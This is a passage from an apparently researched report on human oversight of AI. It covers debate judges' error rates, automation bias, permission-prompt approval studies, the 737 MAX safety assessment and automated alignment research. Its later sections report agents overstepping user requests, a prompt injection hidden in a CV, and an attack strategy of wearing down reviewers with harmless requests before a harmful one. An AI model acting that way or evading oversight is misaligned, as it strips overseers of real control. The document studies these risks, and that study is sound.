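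Bob's set would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and then asking it whether to overwrite the answer each time the debate reaches a question. The copy returns to its saved state after every question, which keeps its choices consistent. Sampling questions from μ shows whether it overwrites too many answers. But the copy would need to have worked out a good strategy in advance, and Irving does not know how well the result holds for debaters with limited computing power.

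### Ordinary questions and deciding questions

People's error rate depends on which questions they are asked. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally face from the ones that trained debaters bring to them. If people err on 1% of ordinary questions, and the debaters steer half of the deciding questions into that 1%, about half of the deciding answers will be wrong, even though people have become no worse at judging.

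Limiting this steering would restore a bound on the error rate. If no question is more than K times as common among the deciding questions as among ordinary ones, the error rate on the deciding questions is at most K times ε, the error rate on ordinary questions. In the example, K is at least 50. Even at K = 50, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% on the deciding questions would require people to be wrong on no more than one ordinary question in 5,000.

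Developers can watch trained debaters to find out which questions they bring to the judge. They could then measure people's error rate on those questions instead of ordinary ones. But if the developers use the measurements to improve the judges and then retrain the debaters, the debaters may move to different questions, where the old error rate no longer applies. This is the same kind of policy-induced shift as when pedestrians react to a car.

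Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, raised the more basic objection that nobody can verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and comparing these with ordinary judges' answers would give some idea of ε if μ is known. Otherwise, he suggested, a developer could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It shows how much error the method can tolerate while remaining useful, but provides no evidence that people's real error rate is lower than that. The first option is better, although it relies on experts being right where ordinary judges are wrong.

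### What happens when people check an AI's answers

Most early debate experiments tested judges on questions about long stories. Buhl and colleagues report that debates made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as the text of the story. This improvement did not appear in experiments where the debaters had little or no extra information. Those experiments are closer to the case of a judge who can see all the evidence but cannot follow it.

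Many of these studies compared debate with a single adviser assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusted that adviser would be right only half the time. A real AI system is usually right, so its judges have good reason to trust it, and they may then miss the cases where it is wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no published experiment in which an oversight method helped human judges more than simply showing them a leading model's own answer.

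Their main experiment had 106 participants, all freelancers based in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how confident they were in each option. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their confidence. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final judgement. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

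GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After about 16 hours of research each, participants in both groups did no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

Participants also became more confident in the model's wrong answers after researching them. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many treated a lack of contrary evidence as support for the model's answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be correct.

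Finding nothing against the AI's answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, so some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose a search finds nothing against the AI in 90% of cases when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. Someone who starts 75% confident should go up to 79% after finding nothing and down to 50% after finding a contradiction. When the AI is wrong, confidence should therefore fall to about 71% on average. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that participants misjudged how informative their searches were. The suggested questions were also a poor guide. For the 12 answers the model got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

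In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who talked to it were right 69%. Others also read arguments the model had written for both options, a minimal form of debate. They scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

These results seem to conflict with a well-known 2022 experiment, in which people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts. On a test of factual knowledge, people were more often right when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and did best when they exchanged none. They had probably answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and a model gets 70% right.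 If the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't, this strategy scores 82%, while the person would score 55% by guessing the rest. The person beats the model without evaluating any of its arguments, but this advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods on people without expertise, so full debates or expert judges might do better. The models they used were also much weaker than today's. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but a judge who has seen a model give 99 right answers has even less reason to check the next one carefully.

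A correct verdict does not show that the judge understood the problem either. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts marked many of the errors, so researchers can test whether someone who rejects a solution has found the real error or just happened to be suspicious. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues have so far used the collection to test AI models, not human judges.

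### How often do experts agree?

Irving's better reply to Wei Dai relies on experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experts agree on whether a research proposal is good, a judgement that matters for AI safety. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI system. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair.

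Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After discussion, agreement was 49%. It rose to 68% only for judgements made after discussion in which the researcher reported strong confidence, and only 65 of 353 judgements were of this kind. For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate agreement on these pairs at 77%. A more usual measure gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

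Some of the disagreement came from haste. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough time for a considered opinion. More time would probably reduce misreadings, but 23% of the disagreements were about facts that nobody yet knew, such as how well a technique would work on other systems. Another 21% were about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success.

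Disagreement between researchers gives a partial answer to Wei Dai, because it sets a minimum for ε even when nobody knows the right answers. If one proposal in each pair really is better, then whenever two researchers disagree, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. With 53% agreement, that is at least 23.5%. Even on the 92 selected pairs, it is at least 11.5%. Disagreement cannot set a maximum, since two researchers who share a mistaken belief will agree and both be wrong.

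The best AI model predicted the researchers' preferences on the selected pairs 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance. This suggests that a developer who uses simulated human judges should measure how well the simulation matches people on each kind of question. It doesn't show that simulation would fail on the questions at the end of a debate, which should be much easier than choosing between research proposals.

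### A convincing safety assessment that is wrong

AI companies may soon rely on AI agents for much of their safety research, including the research used to decide whether the next model is safe to release. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Three of the four people who wrote the debate sketch also contributed to this paper.

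Their argument starts from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding what a laboratory honesty test implies about a more capable model in use. Agents that learn from human approval will make mistakes on such tasks, and the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Learning a goal from people's biased choices carries a similar risk, but here the bias ends up in the evidence about safety.

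Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Some will be unlike anything a person would do, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents with the same training are also likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce more research than people have time to review. In many sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors, but here the first clear sign of an error might be a dangerous model already in use.

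An assessment can also be wrong when every study is sound, because the studies may share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer starts out thinking scheming is as likely as not, and each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is not scheming and a 30% chance if it is. If the papers are independent and all ten are reassuring, the probability of scheming falls to about one in 59,000.

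All ten papers might also rely on a false theory of how models behave, in which case they would be just as reassuring about a scheming model. If there is a 10% chance of this, the probability of scheming is about one in 11. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would not change that probability.

Debate may not solve this. It breaks a conclusion into claims that together imply it, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain results that may fail together. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods cannot do this satisfactorily. Some of the smaller claims will also be difficult to judge, such as claims about how relevant an experiment is, although breaking up the problem helps if they are easier to judge than the original conclusion.

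Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) argues that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects the conceptual parts to be harder to evaluate, but thinks automated experiments could help with those too. His argument is persuasive for experiments that can safely go wrong, but less so for the final decision about a model more capable than any people have tested.

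Progress on measurable problems supports his optimism. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and flattery. The study used benchmarks to measure success, so the agents could not succeed by persuading a human reviewer. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favoured the agents, since the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. The study shows that agents can do useful safety work when there is a good measure of success, but someone still has to judge whether the measure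 captures what matters in a more capable model.

Another reply is that reviewers will know that AI-written research contains hidden errors and will give it less weight. The main harm would then be slower progress, because a huge number of AI-written papers would count for no more than a much smaller number of human ones. That seems a fair prediction about careful reviewers, but giving each paper less weight may not prevent overconfidence. In the example, each reassuring paper tripled the odds against scheming. If a distrustful reviewer multiplied the odds by only 1.5 for each paper, ten papers would still lower the probability of scheming to 1.7%, well below the correct figure of about 9%, and twenty would lower it to 0.03%. To avoid overconfidence, the reviewer has to set a limit on what all the papers can show together, and look for evidence that would still hold if their shared theory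 were false.

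## Can a guarantee rest on a person who must notice and step in?

Unlike the judge in a debate, who is given a question to answer, the safety driver of a self-driving car has to notice unprompted that something is wrong, perhaps after hours without a problem, and stop it in time. Many safety claims depend on someone in the driver's position, and they are only as good as the estimate of p, the probability that this person prevents harm.

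### Five links in a chain

To prevent harm, the person has to see the signal, understand what it means, have enough time left, be able to act, and actually do so. The probability of all five is a product:

p = P(sees) × P(understands) × P(has time) × P(can act) × P(acts),

where each factor is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones did. At 95% each, p is 0.95^5, or about 77%, and nearly one emergency in four ends in harm. To reach 99% overall, every link has to hold about 99.8% of the time. A single weak link also limits the whole chain. If a driver sees the danger only half the time, perfect brakes and perfect reflexes cannot raise p above 50%.

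The formula does not require the links to be independent, but each factor must apply to the emergency the safety claim covers, including whatever else is going wrong at that moment. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX left out those other problems, and 346 people died in the two crashes that followed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that pilots also adjust, or "trim", to avoid having to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It pushed the nose down if either of the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow gave too high a reading, so one faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could stop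 or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Two cutout switches disconnected the motor that moved the stabiliser.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, took part in the investigations of both crashes. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made about pilots when it assessed what would happen if MCAS acted by mistake:

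1. Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot acts immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by trimming.
4. The crew follows the emergency procedures it has learned by heart.

Boeing made the same assumptions about flight controls on all its aircraft, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing concluded that pilots would notice the moving trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier controls, and could return to level flight. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and use the cutout switches. It therefore rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major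 hazard should be rare and might reduce control or add to the crew's work. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so Boeing's optimistic assumptions about pilots led to weaker requirements for the aircraft.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, where its engineers made the stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would. They wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause, so they did not simulate the faulty sensor. In flight, the sensor fault also makes the control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and triggers alerts that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagree. Neither the simulator test nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these warnings.

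Three crews encountered the fault in flight. The first was flying a Lion Air aircraft whose left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook for the entire flight. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and after several more pushes they noticed the pattern. The captain cut off the motor with the cutout switches, put them back to normal, saw the problem return, and cut off the motor again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

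On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, a different crew countered the first two pushes and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly countered the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

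On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft read 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain partly countered the first push and fully countered the second. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have reconnected the motor and trimmed up briefly. Five seconds later MCAS pushed again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

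None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed. The pilots who crashed saw the nose drop and acted on it, but the alarms pointed to several possible problems, and nothing in the cockpit indicated which procedure to carry out first. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the right switches, but by then the aircraft was already hard to hold level.

Boeing had tested how crews responded to the stabiliser moving without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of crews respond correctly when only the stabiliser moves, but 60% do when a faulty sensor also sets off several alarms. A test of the stabiliser alone would then suggest that 1 activation in 100 ends in disaster, when the true figure is 40 in 100. More simulator runs of the same kind would have reduced the estimate's margin of error without correcting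 it.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two would require Boeing, for the 737 MAX, and the makers of all other US-certified transport aircraft to consider how every alert that might accompany a failure affects the pilots, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. A third asks the FAA to notify foreign regulators. Two more call for methods of validating assumptions about pilots, and for rules that make manufacturers use them. The last two call for standards for cockpit tools that show which problem is most urgent, and then for rules that make such tools compulsory. The need for better methods was already known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found that nobody had a way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design.

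When it announced the recommendations, the NTSB (2019) stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigations. The safety assessment was flawed whether or not better pilots could have saved the aircraft, because Boeing had wrongly predicted how ordinary crews would respond.

### A chain measured link by link

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each link held when 36 programmers supervised an AI coding agent. Each programmer had six short tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which the compulsory tests did not detect. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. The table tracks the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome.

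| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Code contained a silent defect | 71 | |
| Programmer checked beyond the compulsory tests | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

The programmers fixed two more defects in other ways, which makes 28 out of 71, or 39%. Most of them checked the agent's work, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not reveal this, nor would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Choosing better checks would not have been enough, because at the measured rates the other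 four links would all have held only about 60% of the time.

The programmers rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A safety case therefore can't use supervisors' confidence as evidence that they are catching errors.

Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Programmers also spent almost twice as long on tasks in which they caught the defect, but some of that time presumably went into fixing it. After the programmers saw the results of their first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but chose better checks and understood the results better.

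A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, people supervising a reliable system will tend to be less careful when it fails, since most of its failures will follow a long series of successes.

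### Approving what an agent does

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or send a message, and their users nearly always agree. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

Safety depends on what share of the dangerous requests people refuse, and measuring that usually means planting some. A high overall approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. It doesn't prove that they trust the system either, since, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

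In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a language model reviews each action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People caught only six commands that the check would have let through, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

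Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on someone else's code and would have lost nothing in a disaster. The check did worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Still, the experiment is large, and a drop from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to explain by low stakes alone, because the stakes were low from the start.

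As users gain experience, they more often let the agent act without asking. An Anthropic study from early 2026, reported by The Decoder, found that new users do this in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, this rises to more than 40% by about 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but it depends more on their noticing problems, and the figures do not measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

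People did much better in an experiment with fewer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaches. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would probably welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

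Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 60%. Yan described every action in plain language, and the session ended after 18 requests. More than a third of those requests were excessive, so people had frequent reminders that the agent could overstep. Harmful requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so Anthropic's setting is more realistic in this respect.

Yan also tested whether people would be safer if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. Asking a person adds protection only if the person sometimes says no. Assignment to this group was not fully random, because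 Yan recruited extra people for it later, but the pattern fits Anthropic's figures.

Better information helps people refuse the right requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the reviewer can't spot the problem without knowing what is in the file.

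Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the harmful requests. The rate fell to 43% when they saw the exact details of the action, and to 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. It was 24% when the display used the same facts to explain what the action would do, but the improvement over the full log could be due to chance. People took 33 seconds with this display, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt, and approved slightly fewer harmless requests.

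The volunteers always saw a correct description of the consequences. In a separate test, the software that has to work out those consequences detected 89% of violations. If reviewers catch 76% of the violations that the software detects and none of the others, the combined system stops about 68% of all violations.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer more often can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 100 actions a day, five of them harmful, and a filter flags 20, including four of the harmful ones. A reviewer who sees only those 20 and catches 80% of the harmful ones stops 3.2 a day on average. A reviewer who has to judge all 100 and catches only half of the harmful ones stops 2.5.

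Some users turn prompts off because there are so many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these 105, the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

### When people rely on the machine's judgement

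Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

AI advice can also lead experts into error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) analysed 560 assessments in which pathology experts made an estimate from a tissue image and then saw the AI's estimate. In 67 cases the expert moved to the AI's side of an important threshold. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Time pressure did not make these new errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

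The results for doctors are better. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In an early one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a later one, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than doctors without it, though they took longer. A 2026 trial found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor. But doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the last two trials. In another experiment, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

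These trials mostly show that AI can help a doctor. A guarantee that relies on a doctor to oversee AI needs evidence that the doctor makes the AI safer, and that evidence is much weaker. But a doctor who accepts slightly worse answers in routine cases and prevents an occasional fatal mistake might save lives without changing the average score, so a safety case would have to measure those rare mistakes separately.

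Supervising an agent can also protect the supervisor. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people use manipulative web pages both alone and while supervising an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervision helped people avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

Displays designed to help people check an AI agent's work do not always make people more accurate at it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Recchia and colleagues found a similar rise in confidence among people who researched an AI's wrong answers.

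### What effective oversight requires

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a general framework for human oversight, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They define oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks sufficiently, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this standard, someone who approves every request provides no effective oversight, even if the law or company policy requires their approval.

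Applying the definition means comparing the harm with and without the overseer, including any harm the overseer causes. In Yan's study, people who had to approve each action also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. That did no damage in a simulated day, but with an automatic insulin pump, one of the framework's test cases, blocking a necessary dose could injure the patient.

Gaube and colleagues give three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer have the skill, authority and willingness to act, and that some action would work in the time available. On the 737 MAX flights, the crews had plenty of information, but the mixture of alarms made it hard to interpret. They also had the authority to use the cutout switches, but once the aircraft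 was badly out of trim, using them was no longer enough to solve the problem.

Poor oversight can be worse than none if it creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. Gaube and colleagues also warn that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and that employers may reward them for accepting the AI's output quickly. A second overseer is not a simple solution, because each may rely on the other to look carefully. The researchers found this kind of risk when they applied their framework to hiring, where responsibility was spread across two overseers.

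The case for human oversight is strongest when skilled, rested people have time and independent information. Greater skill and better information were associated with large improvements in the experiments with programmers and reviewers, and Anthropic's testers did much better before they had seen 50 prompts. People may also have information that an automated check lacks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant and can settle the matter if the agent asks clearly. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

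It also seems to help if people get involved before the agent acts. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of its permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Rejecting a plan does not always prevent harm, since the user may just prefer another approach, but it suggests that people read plans. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers described configuring agents in advance to prevent particular mistakes and revising plans with them before work began. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites. According to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they could correct them.

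*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a meaningful unit of work and then showing all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions at once. It also suggests a second review for actions with serious consequences. People who review a plan or a batch make fewer decisions and have more context for each one. But batch review is suitable only if someone can still undo the work, because the agent finishes it before the review.

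Even the better results are far from 99%. Reviewers who saw the consequences stopped 76% of harmful requests, and advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects. Stopping 76% of harmful actions cuts the harm to about a quarter, which is well worth having, but stopping 13.6% leaves most of it. Nearly all these people were in short experiments with nothing at stake, and few had trained for the role, so professional overseers might do much better. A developer who wants to claim that they do should test them on the failures the safety claim covers.

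### Attacks on the overseer

All these success rates could fall if someone is trying to defeat the oversight. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes the overseer as a new target for attackers. According to the paper, overseers need to know what the system is doing, have the power to change it, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. An attacker can go after any of these, for example by falsifying the data on the overseer's screen, blocking the command that would stop the system, threatening or bribing an overseer, or getting an accomplice hired as one. A capable AI agent under an attacker's control might also try to evade oversight itself. The paper suggests defences such as encryption, training and simulated attacks.

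An attacker can also use the agent to deceive the person it works for. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One agent ranked job applicants according to an instruction hidden in a CV. Only 8.6% of people noticed anything unusual when they had seen just a general warning at the start, compared with 20% when a reminder appeared beside every reply and 25% when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output. The paper gives two conflicting sets of sizes for these groups, so the benefit of the warnings is uncertain, but even with the interrupting alert, three in four people noticed nothing unusual. People with technical expertise did no better than the rest.

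An attack also changes which success rate a safety case should use. If harmful requests arrive at random moments, the right figure is the average over a session, which was 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. But an attacker who controls the agent can have it make 50 harmless requests first, which lowers the person's chance of refusing the harmful one to about 5%.

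## How are assumptions about people audited?

A developer who needs a figure for p, the probability that a human supervisor prevents harm, could cite experiments that support anything from 14% to 76%. To find out which figure applies to a particular system, someone has to audit the assumptions behind it. An audit has five steps, most of which aviation already carries out in some form:

1. List every assumption about people that the safety claim relies on, including any that nobody wrote down.
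2. Work out which of them would change the conclusion if they were false.
3. Test those on representative people, under the conditions of the real failure.
4. Keep checking them once the system is in use.
5. Decide in advance what would end their validity.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

The design of a test can rest on unstated assumptions. Boeing's simulator test for the 737 MAX, for example, relied on the assumption that the fault would not set off several alarms at once. An auditor can look for such assumptions by comparing the test with the real failure item by item, and by asking what each person the safety argument depends on will see, know and have time to do.

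In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, reviewed the official reports on the two crashes. It found no guidance on validating the assumptions about crews in a hazard assessment, and called for a method to validate, document and trace them. Tracing links each assumption to the claims that depend on it, so engineers know which claims to re-examine if the assumption turns out to be false.

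Nobody can prove that a list of assumptions is complete, but two auditors who work separately can estimate how much is missing. Suppose each finds 20 assumptions. If 16 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, and the auditors have found 24 of them. If only 8 are on both, the estimate is 50 and they have found 32. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The estimate will be too low if some assumptions are hard for anyone to spot.

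Many of the assumptions on the list may not matter much. About three quarters of the parents in the school-choice experiment were not truthful, as the mechanism assumed they would be, and it still worked fairly well. The auditor therefore works out how wrong each assumption can be before the safety claim fails. For example, if a claim assumes that a supervisor catches 99% of a car's dangerous states and the true figure is 98%, harm is twice as frequent as claimed.

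Varying one assumption at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a pilot has 12 seconds to prevent a crash, and the designers assume 4 seconds to recognise the problem and 4 to deal with it. If either step takes 7 seconds, the pilot still finishes in 11, but if both do, the pilot needs 14. The two delays will probably occur together, since a confusing failure slows down both recognition and action.

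### Aviation's methods since the 737 MAX

In August 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration replaced its 1988 guidance on safety assessment with *System Design and Analysis*, also known as Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. Under the circular, a manufacturer that relies on a crew's response should verify that the aircraft gives the signal for it, that crews will recognise the signal, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. The manufacturer should also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. If crews may not respond as expected, it has to work out which tasks or systems to change, which can make the design safer even when nobody knows how often crews fail.

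The guidance is much weaker when the specialists are satisfied. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the signal seems recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the crew's action as successful, which in effect sets its probability of success to 100%. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the crew responds. The FAA's standard for catastrophic failures is no more than one in a billion flight hours, so crews could fail at most once in every 10,000 faults, and a judgement that the signal is recognisable cannot establish that they are that reliable.

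Reliable numbers would be hard to get. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, reviewed the research for the FAA and found little published data on pilots' response times, partly because manufacturers keep their own results private. The times they did find depend heavily on the situation:

| Situation | Response time |
|---|---|
| Alert that requires immediate action (1980s simulator studies of one aircraft) | 8 to 11 seconds |
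| Instruction from a collision-avoidance system (early simulator study) | 1 to 7 seconds |
| The same kind of instruction, after 40 seconds' warning of the other aircraft | Under 2 seconds |
| Automation unexpectedly stops a descent | 18 seconds on average for the 7 of 16 pilots who assessed it correctly |
| Bird strike and loss of engine thrust (Hudson River, 2009) | 35 seconds, assumed by investigators |

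Cardosi and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer can infer little about one emergency from response times measured in another, and that any simulator result is a "best case". They also argue against assigning error rates to crews as if pilots were components, because people do not behave identically under identical conditions. That objection is fair for a single universal rate, but a supervisor's success rate in one specific emergency is still worth measuring, even if the result is imprecise.

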